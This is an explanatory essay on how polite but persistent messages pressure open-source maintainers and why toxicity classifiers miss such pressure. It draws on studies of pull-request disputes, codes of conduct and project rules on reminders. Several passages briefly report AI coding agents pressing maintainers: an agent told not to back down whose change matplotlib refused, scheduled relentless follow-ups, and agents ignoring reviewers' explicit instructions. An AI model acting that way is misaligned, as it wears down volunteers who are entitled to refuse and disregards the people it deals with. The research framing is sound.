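# Pressure without insult: how civil messages wear down open-source maintainers, and why toxicity classifiers miss it

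## How contribution disputes arise and what a toxicity classifier does

Anyone may read, copy and change the code of open-source software. Much of the world's computing depends on such software, including small projects that a few people look after in their spare time. Anyone may propose a change to a project, but only a *maintainer*, a person with authority to accept or refuse changes, often an unpaid volunteer, can put it into the official version. A *contribution dispute* is a disagreement between a maintainer and somebody else over whether the project should accept a change, act on a report or hand over a role. Most of these disputes are ordinary and short. Some continue long after the technical arguments have run out, with one side trying to wear the other down, and this can happen even when everyone stays polite.

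### One pull request, start to finish

Disputes usually happen in a *pull request*, which is a proposed change to a project's code with the discussion attached to it. Suppose someone uses a small program that reads dates out of text files, and wants it to accept dates written with slashes. The project is on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. The contributor first creates either a branch (a parallel line of development inside the project) or a fork (a personal copy of the whole project), then edits the code there and saves the edits in batches called commits. The contributor then opens a pull request to ask the project to merge those commits into its main code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the pull request's page shows the description, the comments, a timeline of activity, the commits, the results of automated tests and a line-by-line view of what would change. The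 messages on that page, in order, are the *thread*.

According to GitHub's *About pull request reviews*, a reviewer can then leave comments, approve the change or request changes that the contributor must make before merging. Anyone who can read the project can submit a review, which on a public project means anyone with an account. In the example, the tests pass, but the maintainer requests changes because 03/04 could mean the third of April or the fourth of March. The contributor adds a setting that lets users choose. The maintainer now worries that the setting will need documentation, generate questions and have to keep working for years, so they thank the contributor and close the pull request without merging it.

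Tests can show that the code works, but they can't settle whether the project should take it on. That is a judgement about future work, and the person who makes it is usually the person who will do the work. The contributor may have spent a weekend on the change, or may have an employer who needs it. Both people can be reasonable and still disagree. The conversation can also continue after the pull request is closed, because people can still comment on it.

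*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) identifies five functions of a pull request: grouping changes for merging, letting people review them, recording why the project accepted or rejected them, recording who proposed and who approved them, and giving outsiders a way to contribute. So the refusal, its stated reason and the name of the person who refused are all on one public page where strangers can reply. The paper also cites earlier research by Tsay and colleagues, who found that the amount of discussion on a pull request influenced whether the project accepted it. Discussion of a change is therefore part of how projects decide, though this finding does not show that pressing harder gets a change accepted.

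### What a maintainer can do about it

Requesting changes and closing are the everyday powers. They act on the proposal. Two stronger ones act on the people.

The first is locking. According to GitHub's *Locking conversations*, people with write access to a project can lock a thread temporarily or permanently, after which only they and the project's other insiders can comment. Reactions and votes stop too. Whoever locks the thread can give a reason that everyone can see, but outsiders can't see who locked it. GitHub says locking is meant to defuse "a heated interaction" and considers it appropriate when the whole conversation is unconstructive or breaks the project's rules of behaviour.

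According to GitHub's *Blocking a user from your organization*, the owners and moderators of an organisation (GitHub's term for a shared account that holds one or more projects) can go further and block any non-member, for a fixed time or indefinitely. A blocked user can no longer open pull requests, report problems or comment in the organisation's projects, or make new forks of them. The user's existing comments remain unless the moderator hides them, and the user gets no direct notice of the block unless the moderator chooses to send one.

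A maintainer can easily justify using either tool against someone who swears at people, but has a harder time when the person has written eleven courteous messages. GitHub offers "too heated" as a reason for locking a thread, but that is plainly untrue of a courteous one. If the maintainer calls the thread "not constructive", the other person is likely to dispute that, just as courteously, somewhere else.

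Many projects also have a *code of conduct*, a published document that sets standards for how people should treat each other and describes what happens when someone breaks them. GitHub's *Adding a code of conduct to your project* mentions procedures for handling abuse and dealing with problems between members. A code of conduct applies to maintainers as well as contributors, so either side can invoke it.

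### AI agents and their operators

Until recently, one could assume that a person had typed each message in a thread. Now the sender may be an *AI agent*, a language model that takes actions by itself, such as opening pull requests and posting comments. A program gives the model a goal and a list of available actions, such as running a command, editing a file or posting a reply. The model names its next action in text, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. A reviewer's comment enters the loop as more text. If the goal is to get a change merged, the agent responds to a request for changes with a revision and a reply, and it can do the same after the next refusal.

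The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets up an agent and is responsible for it. The operator chooses the agent's goal, supplies its account and decides how closely to supervise it. A maintainer may not be able to tell whether the operator reads every comment before the agent posts it or leaves the agent to run unattended.

The numbers are large and they are growing quickly. GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's first draft, more than 40% of the month's total, as reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). In March the share was 17%. Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, was a guest on the podcast AI & I, whose notes put the March count at 17 million. (Treude and Baltes attach nearly the same figure to June, but GitHub describes September as roughly six times March, which fits the earlier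 month.)

Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that the figure is a minimum, because GitHub can count only the agents it can detect. But EconoTimes notes that the report's activity totals generally include private projects, so many of these pull requests probably went to paid colleagues who had asked for them. The figure also doesn't measure disputes, and most agents that open pull requests are doing routine work that somebody wants done.

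Still, volunteers have to spend time reading each proposal that reaches them. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about one in four incoming pull requests was low in quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern. These figures are impressions, and the survey question combined bad code with AI-generated code, though the two are different. The same article includes a counterexample from the file-transfer project curl. Its leader, Daniel Stenberg, said in 2025 that the project was overwhelmed by worthless AI-written security reports, but by April 2026 he was receiving a growing number of very good ones, nearly all made with AI's help.

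The more useful figure for understanding disputes is how often projects refuse contributions. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, examined 294 widely used projects with more than two million pull requests and issues (an issue is a thread that reports a bug or asks for a feature). They compared what happened in 2025 with a projection of earlier trends. The volume of pull requests rose and the share that projects merged fell. For people who contributed only once, the merge rate was 18.18% below the projection. The method is crude because it uses 2025 as the dividing line and cannot easily separate the effect of AI from other changes around that time. Whatever the cause, more proposals and a lower merge rate leave more people with a refusal or no reply, and any of them can respond in the comments.

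Written rules might prevent some of the arguments, but most projects in the survey that Zorz describes either had none on AI-assisted work or were still drafting them. About a third formally allowed it and one in ten banned it. When Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents about the strain on pull requests, they found nine by maintainers. All nine raised unsettled expectations between maintainers and contributors, seven raised the question of who is responsible for a change, and none complained about volume as such. Nine documents is a small sample, and Treude and Baltes do not present their collection as representative, but the findings suggest that maintainers are bothered more by their relationship with contributors than by the number of contributions. The Ghostty terminal project, which wrote one of the nine, blames agents for removing "the natural effort-based backpressure" that used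 to hold back careless contributions. That effort also limited careless persistence, because people had to write each follow-up themselves.

Maintainers often cannot tell whether a contributor is a person or an agent. Wasser (2026), in *When the Human Disappears*, recounts a discussion among fifteen maintainers at the EuroPython conference. One of them had suspected a contributor of being an agent, pressed the point, and found a person. Wasser, who maintains the all-contributors bot, banned an account that was "clearly an agent". Within hours, it had posted frivolous review comments and submitted dozens of pull requests for issues that nobody had yet assessed. Its speed made it recognizable as an agent, but an operator could avoid this by slowing the agent down.

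### What a toxicity classifier does

A *toxicity classifier* is software that scores text for how rude, disrespectful or hostile it is. Sites that get more comments than their moderators can review often use one to decide which comments a person should look at first. Researchers use the same tools to search for hostile exchanges in collections too big to read.

The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Perspective, a scoring service built by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Perspective counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that people would probably quit the conversation because of it. "Unreasonable" covers more than insults. The definition also depends partly on a comment's effect on other people, which a classifier cannot observe because it receives only the text.

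Text goes in and a number between 0 and 1 comes out. To build such a system, engineers collect a large number of comments and pay people to read each one and mark whether it is toxic. A model then learns which patterns of words go with which marks, and applies what it has learned to comments that nobody has marked. In Perspective's case the score is an estimate of how likely a reader is to find the comment toxic. So 0.9 means that about nine readers in ten would probably object. It does not mean that the comment is nearly as bad as a comment can be. "Only an idiot would close this" might score around 0.9, and "Thanks for taking a look! Is there anything I can do to help you reconsider?" around 0.02. (Both numbers are for illustration.)

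Whoever runs the classifier picks a *threshold*, say 0.8, and the software flags every comment that scores at or above it. The site then chooses what to do with flagged comments, such as hiding them, putting them in a moderator's queue or showing the author a warning. The simplest and most common approach is *message-level scoring*, in which the software scores each comment without using the messages around it or the sender's history.

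*Precision* is the share of the classifier's flags that are correct, and *recall* is the share of toxic comments that it flags. For example, suppose readers judge 40 of 1,000 comments to be toxic. With the threshold at 0.8, the classifier flags 25 comments, and 20 of those are among the 40. Precision is 20 out of 25, or 80%, and recall is 20 out of 40, or 50%. With the threshold lowered to 0.5, the classifier flags 64 comments and catches 32 of the 40, so recall rises to 80% but precision falls to 50%. Moving the threshold usually improves one measure and worsens the other, and the better choice depends on how much harm a false alarm does and whom it affects.

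Overall accuracy, the more familiar measure, is nearly useless when toxic comments are rare. A program that never flagged anything would classify 960 of these 1,000 comments correctly.

Recall also depends on who identified the 40 real cases and by what standard. If the readers were marking rudeness, they would not have counted a polite message in a campaign to exhaust somebody. A classifier could find all 40 cases, have a recall of 100%, and still miss the whole campaign.

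A thread can be coercive even when every message in it is civil. What would a maintainer, or a piece of software, have to look at to distinguish it from a thread in which a contributor is merely stubborn, and perhaps right?

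## What counts as pressure without insult

Suppose the contributor whose date-format change was turned down writes back two days later, and then every few days for a month. The messages are all courteous. In one, the contributor mentions that other users are waiting, and in another, asks whether the maintainer has had time to reconsider. None adds anything new about whether 03/04 is in March or April. The maintainer starts to dread the notifications, and merging the change begins to look like the easiest way to stop them.

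*Non-toxic pressure* is an attempt to change a decision by making refusal costly, in messages that contain no insult, slur or threat. It has four conditions:

1. The target is entitled to make the decision.
2. The sender wants the decision changed.
3. The messages work by raising the cost of refusing, and not only by giving reasons.
4. No single message contains an insult, a slur or a threat.

### Removing the conditions one at a time

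The first condition is that the target has the right to decide. If the project's members have voted to accept the slash format and the maintainer just hasn't merged it, a contributor who asks about it every week is asking the maintainer to carry out a decision that other people made. The messages may be equally tiresome, but the maintainer has no refusal of their own to defend. Neither does a company when a paying customer chases it for a repair it promised. Users of open-source software rarely have a claim like that, because the usual licences promise no support.

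Messages count as pressure only if the sender wants the maintainer's decision changed. A student writing a thesis on date formats might send a dozen polite questions about why the maintainer refused a change. Answering them takes up an evening, but the student only wants an explanation. The best evidence of what a sender wants is usually what would satisfy them. This test also applies to AI agents, without having to settle whether a language model can want anything. If an operator tells an agent to get a change merged, and the agent responds to every refusal by trying again, the condition is met in the sense that matters to the maintainer.

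The most important condition is that refusal has a downside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an account on which nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail manipulate people by giving refusal a downside. On this account, rational persuasion exerts no pressure, coercion exerts the most, and manipulation is somewhere in between. In one example, from a 1986 book by Faden, Beauchamp and King, a patient isn't convinced that a drug is the best choice but takes it because refusing would be awkward and upset the doctor.

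A message that adds no burden to saying no can only persuade. If the contributor finds a reliable way to detect which date format a file uses, the maintainer may find it harder to say no because the change is now better. A rough test is whether the message would press equally hard for a bad change, as "Just checking in again!" would and the detection method would not. Real messages often mix pressure and persuasion, which is why the condition includes the word "only". A follow-up might contain a useful bug report and a remark about how disappointed everyone is. The remark is still pressure, even though the bug report deserves an answer.

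Philosophers disagree about how much manipulation can be explained as pressure. Some define manipulation as trickery or hidden influence, and most of those who write about pressure think it explains only some cases. Non-toxic pressure can be open. A teenager who nags for a new phone, another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doesn't hide what they want.

Finally, if one of the messages contains an insult, the pressure is still there but is easier to see and act on. So the fourth condition picks out cases that are hard to detect, which may be milder or worse than the others. Its boundary is also unclear, because people disagree about what is insulting. Ferreira, Cheng and Adams (2021), in *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon*, showed developers at a conference three emails from the Linux kernel's mailing list. Two sentiment-analysis programs had rated one of the emails negative.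 Half of the developers thought that email was civil, 30% thought it uncivil and the rest weren't sure. Its recipient, who happened to be in the room, explained that the sender was a colleague of twenty years who wasn't a native English speaker.

The definition doesn't require the attempt to succeed or the sender to act in bad faith. It also leaves open whether the pressure is legitimate, which needs a separate test. Someone who keeps politely raising a security hole that the maintainer has dismissed is making it harder to refuse, but may be helping everyone involved.

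A case from 2024 seems to meet all four conditions. Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024), in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, describe a series of emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects. The emails implored the foundation to update one project to "address any critical vulnerabilities", but named none. The foundation therefore had nothing to check, yet refusing would look negligent. Whoever wrote the emails also wanted to become a maintainer, despite having done little for the project. Ginn and Arasaratnam list "friendly yet aggressive and persistent pursuit" of maintainers as a warning sign, and they advise maintainers to notice when an exchange leaves them feeling inadequate. That feeling is a reason to look more closely, but it is weak evidence on its own, since a fair question about a real mistake can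 also cause it.

### Neighbouring notions

"Only an idiot would close this" is toxic whether or not the writer is trying to get anything reopened. Toxicity and civil pressure overlap by definition, because a month of follow-ups can be unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. In practice, researchers mostly identify toxicity by wording. Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025), in *The Landscape of Toxicity*, ran a classifier over 101.5 million pull-request comments from 2,828 projects and read a sample of 600 by hand. Profanity was the most common kind of toxicity, followed by trolling and insults.

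Incivility is broader and depends on tone. Ferreira and colleagues build on an earlier definition of it as features of a discussion that convey "an unnecessarily disrespectful tone". One of their examples, a sarcastic remark about a late reply ("Only about a year and a half late, nice!"), is rude but doesn't ask anyone to reverse a decision. They read 1,545 emails about changes that the Linux kernel had rejected and judged 112 of them uncivil. Maintainers wrote 86 of the 112, although individual maintainers were not significantly ruder than individual contributors. The kernel is only one project and is known for its bluntness, but this suggests that rules about tone could end up being enforced mostly against the maintainers who reject changes.

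An open threat, such as "Merge this or I'll publish your home address", is close to the coercive end of the scale. Ferreira and colleagues use "threat" more loosely. One of their examples calls a proposal "a complete non-starter" unless the other person can deal with a set of problems, and reviewers routinely set such conditions. In the definition of non-toxic pressure, a threat means announcing that the sender will harm the target. A hint such as "People are starting to notice how this project treats newcomers" doesn't announce any harm, so it can still be part of non-toxic pressure.

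In research on code review, *pushback* goes in the opposite direction. *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review* (Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the perception of "unnecessary interpersonal conflict" while a reviewer is blocking a change. An example would be a reviewer who demands a fifth rewrite to suit a personal taste in variable names. The Google developers in the study most often volunteered examples of long delays, excessive nitpicking and confrontational comments.

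Most of this research treats the author of the code as the person who suffers. *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* (Murphy-Hill and Cheng, 2022) found that the amount of pushback code authors receive varied with their demographic group. *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review* (2022) notes that few studies had looked at conflict in code review, and that each covered a single aspect, such as pushback or profanity. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), which proposes an AI agent to monitor review comments, also describes toxic comments as attacks on the pull request's author.

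Non-toxic pressure is aimed at the reviewer. A reviewer can block a change by withholding approval, while an author can only argue, give up or make blocking unpleasant. The same thread can contain both pushback from the reviewer and pressure on the reviewer. Some developers Egelman and colleagues interviewed responded to pushback by bringing a manager or an expert into the review. That is a sensible remedy if the reviewer was being unfair, but a reviewer with good reasons to refuse may experience it as pressure.

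A large volume of poor contributions also burdens maintainers, but it differs from pressure. If an agent opens forty bad pull requests in a weekend and never replies to a comment, reviewing them takes a lot of time, but refusing them is easy because the maintainer can close all forty and hear no more about it. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents often disappeared when a reviewer asked for repeated revisions, which wastes the reviewer's time but doesn't press anyone to say yes. Longer exchanges aren't necessarily pressure either. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The extra rounds may have gone into fixing the code.

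### Entitled comments

Entitlement is the concept closest to pressure without insult, and the main source on it is Miller, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Did You Miss My Comment or What?* They wanted to know what toxicity looks like in GitHub issues, but toxic issues are too rare to find by random sampling, so they searched in four ways. They ran a toxicity detector over 13.4 million issues and 14.5 million comments from the spring of 2020, and searched the same comments for "code of conduct", a phrase people often use when they object to someone's behaviour. They also collected issues that maintainers had locked as "too heated" and recovered deleted issues. When they read a random sample of the results from each search, most were not toxic. False alarms ranged from 69% of the comments flagged by the detector to 98% of the deleted issues. They selected 100 toxic issues from the confirmed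 cases, with at most two from any project.

Of these issues, 55 contained insults, 25 entitlement, 23 unprofessional remarks such as crude jokes, 21 arrogance and 17 trolling. Many fell into more than one group. None contained overt hate speech.

Entitled comments stood out because earlier research hadn't found them to be a common problem on other sites. In these comments, users make demands as if they had paid for the software or had a contract. They insist on priority or complain that a feature is taking too long. Miller and colleagues connect this to the odd position of free software, where users get what looks like free support from people who owe them nothing. The researchers found no such comments in the less popular projects, possibly because users expect less of those projects.

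Some of these users kept going after the maintainers thought the matter was settled. In one case, a user complained about the wording of documentation, and several contributors discussed it, made changes and closed the issue. The user then opened a new issue to complain that the contributors had ignored the essence of the problem. Miller and colleagues note that entitlement and arrogance often offend through what the message says rather than through strong words, which makes them harder to detect.

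That is close to non-toxic pressure, but an entitled person may shout once and leave, while a humble-sounding contributor can press for months without demanding anything. We also can't learn from the study how common the quieter behaviour is. Apart from the deleted issues, each search found only issues that a person or program had already reacted to, and the researchers kept only those with a comment that they, as outsiders, judged toxic. They would probably have missed a thread in which a maintainer gave in after thirty civil messages.

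A more recent study has a similar blind spot. *Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (Imran and Sarker, 2025) used two automated detectors to select 203 bug-report threads from 8,723 across 100 GitHub projects, which excluded any thread that neither detector flagged. The two researchers then read the 203 threads and judged 81 toxic. In 41 of those, the person who opened the thread wrote the toxic comment. People from outside the project wrote the first toxic comment in 56 of the 81. In 17 threads, the trouble arose because a user thought a bug was critical and the maintainers had dismissed it or been slow to deal with it.

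In this sample, hostility mostly came from people who needed something from the project, and non-toxic pressure comes from them too. But only two of the 81 threads were pull requests, so the findings may not apply when maintainers reject code. Hostility also did not seem to get bugs fixed. Only about a third of the bugs were resolved in threads that contained vulgarity, insults, entitlement or frustration, though users may have become angry because nobody was fixing the bugs.

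Codes of conduct have been slow to cover any of this. In a blog post about the GitHub study, Cipriani asked why no code of conduct seemed to mention entitlement. The Contributor Covenant, a template that thousands of communities use, named the other four kinds of toxicity but not that one. The Organization for Ethical Source (2025), which maintains the template, released a major rewrite in July 2025. One project's *Code of Conduct*, adapted from the new version, still doesn't mention entitlement, but it counts as harassment "engaging in unnecessary personal attention after any clear request to stop". Insults come under a separate heading, so a person can break the harassment rule while staying polite. But the rule applies only after a maintainer has clearly asked the person to stop, and the person can still reply that a question about a pull request isn't personal attention.

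### Three borderline messages

One user in the bug-report study wrote "Why is it so hard to install this thing?" and added, with an obscenity and three exclamation marks, that the installation had already taken three hours. Imran and Sarker classified this as vulgarity, and a toxicity classifier would probably flag it. The message is rude, but it isn't pressure, because the maintainer hasn't refused anything and the message doesn't make any particular decision harder. The user is venting and probably wants help.

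Suppose a maintainer has closed a pull request and receives this: "Thanks so much for all your work! No rush at all. I've told my team we'll have this by Friday and I'd hate to let them down, so is there anything I can do to help you get it in?" This is light pressure, though nobody would call it toxic. The Friday promise has no bearing on whether the change is any good, but it makes the maintainer responsible for disappointing strangers over a commitment the maintainer never made. The offer of help also implies that the answer will be yes. The writer may not have intended any of this, and most maintainers could shrug off one such message.

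The hardest case is the question that gave the GitHub study its title. A user unhappy with the response time on one issue opened another to ask "did you miss my comment or what?" The last two words are rude. Without them, the question is a normal reminder, and whether it exerts pressure depends on what happened before. If the maintainer has been silent for three weeks, there is no refusal to overturn, and the comment may really have been missed. If the maintainer has already said no, the user is treating that refusal as an oversight and making the maintainer repeat it.

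## Relentless follow-ups

*Relentless follow-ups* are repeated messages that add no new information and either continue after the maintainer has answered or arrive before a reasonable wait has passed. Asking "did you miss my comment?" once is a reminder. Relentless follow-ups can be comments on the thread, private emails or new pull requests containing the same change. They don't have to come quickly. In 2022, the emails that pressed the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool, came days or weeks apart.

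A maintainer who hasn't answered yet has decided to look at other things first, and someone who follows up every day is trying to change that decision.

### What a follow-up costs

A follow-up with nothing new in it takes almost as long to check as one with something important. The maintainer has to open the thread, remember a conversation from weeks ago, work out whether anything has changed and decide whether to reply. If the maintainer doesn't reply, strangers who find the thread later will see several polite questions and no answer, and may conclude that nobody maintains the project. Replying avoids that impression but invites another message.

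Suppose merging the slash-date change would take twenty minutes and each reply takes five. After four replies, the maintainer has spent as long refusing the change as merging it would have taken, and doesn't know how many more messages will come. The maintainer refused because the change would need years of upkeep, but that work comes later, while the next message may come within days. Agreeing can therefore feel like less work than refusing, even when the upkeep will take far more time.

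The burden grows with the number of threads. In an invented example, a maintainer has 30 open threads, and each gets one follow-up every three days, which makes ten follow-ups a day. At five minutes per reply, they take 50 minutes a day, or nearly six hours a week, and none of that time improves the software. If 30 different people are writing, the follow-ups can exhaust the maintainer even though each person has sent only about ten short notes in a month and may not know about the others.

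A person has to get over the awkwardness of asking again before sending a reminder, but an operator can schedule an AI agent to check its open pull requests every three days. The model reads each thread and writes a comment that refers to the maintainer's last reply, so the reminders don't have to look alike. Thirty threads take the operator about as much effort as one, while the maintainer still spends five minutes on each reply.

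The maintainer also gets less in return. A beginner who gets help may become a colleague, but one volunteer quoted by Afroz et al. felt that "we are doing free work for robots to validate their code".

Some defences depend on the sender having limited time. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, recommends closing a project to new contributions at weekends, because people who care about their contribution will come back. That would give the maintainer a rest, but it wouldn't filter out an agent, which can try again on Monday without taking up more of the sender's time.

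### What agents have done after silence or refusal

Most of the available evidence shows agents giving up rather than following up relentlessly. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read 654 rejected pull requests from 2025, with equal numbers from five coding agents and from human developers. Inactivity accounted for 32.1% of rejections for Devin, one of the agents, compared with 2.8% for humans. Devin can automatically close its own inactive pull requests, and in one case it commented that there had been no activity for more than seven days. This is a product setting, though, and the same timer could have posted a reminder instead.

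*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* uses a strict definition of abandonment and finds that agents rarely disappeared during review, with rates of 3.8% overall and 10% for OpenAI's Codex. A pull request counted as abandoned only if it received human feedback, got no new commit for more than 14 days afterwards and was rejected. The measure ignores the agent's comments, so an agent that posted daily reminders without changing its code would also have counted as having disappeared.

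Some agents do ask for attention. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that 15 of 326 unmerged bug fixes closed without a reviewer's response, although the agent had explicitly requested a review. One request is reasonable, and the figure doesn't show whether any agent asked again. Agents can also stop responding for technical reasons. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 23 rejections to problems on the provider's side, such as an agent becoming unreachable, and reports three cases in which usage limits stopped an agent from continuing.

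An agent that keeps replying may not be making progress. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) describes agents that kept failing to follow reviewers' explicit instructions, even after several rounds. One frustrated reviewer called Devin a "dumb\*ss". A toxicity classifier would probably flag that comment but nothing the agent had written.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) provides the most recent figures. It examines 1,779 pull requests, dating up to July 2026, that maintainers or their bots had flagged as "AI slop", meaning low-value AI-generated work. Submitters protested against the flag or the closure in only 4.1% of them, or about 73. Half of the unmerged pull requests closed within about six hours, so few of them had time to turn into long disputes. But the study didn't separate people from agents, and it counted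 even a single question about the decision as a protest. Two projects supplied about 42% of the sample.

None of these studies counted reminders. Three of them also use the same collection of agent pull requests, which ends in August 2025, and agents have changed a lot since then. Operators' instructions matter too. In 2026, the plotting library matplotlib refused a change from an agent whose operator had told it not to back down. So relentless follow-ups by agents are easy to set up, but nobody has shown that they are common.

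### Projects' own rules on reminders

Several large projects have written down how long they think contributors should reasonably wait for a reply. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, send most changes by email as *patches*. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *submitting patches*, contributors should expect comments within two to three weeks and wait at least one week before reminding anyone, or longer at busy times. After a couple of weeks, they may send an unchanged patch again with "RESEND" in the subject line, so that reviewers know they don't need to look for anything new.

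The two-to-three-week estimate dates from October 2023, when the developer Mark Brown argued that the existing guidance gave contributors unrealistic expectations. Corbet (2023) replied to Brown's patch, *Suggest a longer expected time for responses*, that he had hoped for more comments on such a significant change, but he accepted it.

Reminders are more welcome in LLVM, a large collection of compiler-building tools. Its policy sets one week as the courteous interval for a "ping", which can be a comment containing only that word. If a patch is urgent, its author should explain why and may ping every couple of days. In the invented example, weekly reminders on 30 threads would take about 21 minutes a day to answer, and reminders every two days would take 75, so even polite contributors who follow the rules can use up a lot of a maintainer's time.

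In *Pinging patches* (2012), a developer of the GNU C Library, which many Linux programs rely on, went further and proposed that contributors "ping (and keep pinging)" any patch left unreviewed for about a week. The developer reasoned that nobody might review a patch because each reader lacked the time or confidence to do so. A project may therefore want repeated reminders, and a rule against all repetition would punish people for helping.

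The kernel's networking developers take nearly the opposite view. According to their section of the Linux kernel documentation, emails containing just "ping" or "bump" are "considered rude". They want confused contributors to describe their best guess about what happens next and ask whether it is right. A public queue shows the status of each networking patch, and the developers put the chance that they have missed an active one close to zero. A bare ping therefore gives them no new information, though on a project without such a queue it might remind maintainers of something they have forgotten.

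The networking rules also ask contributors to wait at least 24 hours between versions and to have no more than 15 patches awaiting review for each of the two main branches. The patch limit restricts how many patches one contributor can follow up on at once, which matters more when an agent sends the follow-ups.

Rules can also stop authors from taking advantage of a reviewer's silence. LLVM requires explicit approval and tells authors neither to assume that silence means consent nor to set a deadline for objections. "I'll merge this on Friday unless anyone objects" would therefore break the rules, even if it sounded friendly.

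These rules are weakest on when to stop. The networking developers use the status "Rejected" to mean that they don't expect a new version, which comes close to a stopping point. LLVM's policy sets no maximum number of pings. Greene (2019), in a discussion of LLVM's review rules, described pinging once a week for a month or more without an answer and asked what an author should do then. In *Improve code-review process for clang-tidy*, a contributor to one of LLVM's tools complained that unanswered pings were discouraging and pointed to another patch that had been stuck for four months.

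In *How to get a review for a patch* (2019), an LLVM reviewer recommended pinging after one week and writing to the main developers' list after another week. The contributor had been trying to reach the reviewer through an old account. The reviewer had probably received a notification anyway, but it was buried under other email. Nobody had refused to review the patch, and without a follow-up it might have waited much longer.

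Together, the rules suggest waiting at least a week, sending reminders about weekly after that, asking a specific question, and seeking another reviewer if nobody answers. Once a maintainer clearly refuses, further messages should add something new. This last step is partly an inference, because most of the rules cover silence rather than refusal. The rules also come from projects with many reviewers. A volunteer who maintains a small program alone may need more than a week, and there may be nobody else to ask.

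### When repetition is reasonable

Suppose a contributor submitted a fix for a security hole three weeks ago and nobody has replied. A reminder adds no new information, but it isn't a relentless follow-up, because the contributor has waited a reasonable time. Without a reminder, the fix could even be lost. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) describes a bot that labels a pull request "Stale" after 60 days without activity and closes it seven days later. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that 12.3% of rejected security-related pull requests from AI agents had closed automatically after a period of inactivity.

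The case changes if the maintainer has explained that attackers can't reach the faulty code. A contributor who then asks for the fix every week without addressing that explanation meets the definition. The contributor might still be right about the danger, and the most useful follow-up would then show how an attacker could reach the code.

A message with a new test result usually falls outside the definition, but the result has to be one that could change the maintainer's decision. A test showing that the program can now tell which date format a file uses deserves a reply, but a report that the old tests still pass on another 500 files doesn't, because the maintainer never doubted that the code ran. This matters with agents, which can produce a new but irrelevant result for every reminder.

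People also repeat themselves because a reply didn't answer their question. Suppose the contributor asks whether the slash format could go in a separate add-on, and the maintainer answers, "We don't want this in the main program." Asking again is reasonable, since the maintainer hasn't addressed the add-on. The contributor can make the second message easier to answer by narrowing it: "I understand that it won't go in the main program. Would you link to an add-on if I maintained it myself?" If the maintainer says no, the contributor has an answer, and a third message claiming that the maintainer still hasn't understood would be a relentless follow-up.

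## Appeals to community norms and authority

A contributor whose reminders aren't working can start arguing about the refusal instead of the code. An *appeal to norms or authority* cites a rule, a shared value or an organisation with authority to make refusing look like a violation. In the slash-date dispute, the contributor might write, "Our code of conduct says we welcome newcomers, and closing someone's first contribution doesn't seem to fit with that." The maintainer, who closed the pull request because the change would need years of upkeep, now also has to defend their own behaviour in front of anyone who reads the thread.

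A contributor who wants a change merged needs only one sentence to accuse the maintainer of breaking a community rule. To answer, the maintainer has to find the rule, read it and explain why it doesn't apply, preferably without sounding defensive. If the maintainer ignores the accusation, readers may assume it is true. Merging the change would end both the argument about the rule and the argument about the change.

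Many of these appeals are correct, though, and projects write rules so that people can cite them. Pointing out a rule that applies is ordinary persuasion.

### Three questions

The norm can be a written rule, an unwritten value such as openness or merit, the supposed wishes of the community, or an outside authority such as an employer or a security need. The same test works for all of them:

1. Does the norm exist?
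2. Does it cover this case?
3. Does the person citing it accept the body that interprets it?

To answer the first question, the contributor needs a link to the rule or, if it is unwritten, past examples of the project following it. The second question applies to the remedy as well as the situation. For example, a rule that maintainers must explain their refusals entitles the contributor to an explanation, but not to a merge.

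The third question is whether the contributor will accept a ruling against them. Someone who cites the code of conduct again after the project's conduct team has found that nobody broke it accepts the team's authority only when it helps them. Often nobody can tell until the team has ruled, but the maintainer can ask in advance, "If they disagree with you, will you leave it there?"

This question is hardest to apply on small projects. Chris Hughes of the security company Endor Labs estimated that a quarter of open-source security projects have only one maintainer, according to The Record's *Researchers stop 'credible takeover attempt' similar to XZ Utils backdoor incident*. A lone maintainer has to interpret the rules about their own behaviour, so a contributor who rejects that interpretation may have good reason. A fairer question is whether the contributor would accept an answer from anyone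 else, such as a foundation that hosts the project.

### Written rules

Suppose the maintainer had closed the pull request with "Learn to read before you waste my time." The contributor could reasonably cite the code of conduct's ban on insults, report the comment to the code's reporting address and accept the result. This appeal passes all three questions, although it doesn't get the slash format merged. Qiu, Vasilescu and colleagues noticed that maintainers also cite codes of conduct when replying to toxic comments, so they searched for the phrase "code of conduct" to find toxic pull requests (*Detecting Interpersonal Conflict in Issues and Code Review*, 2022).

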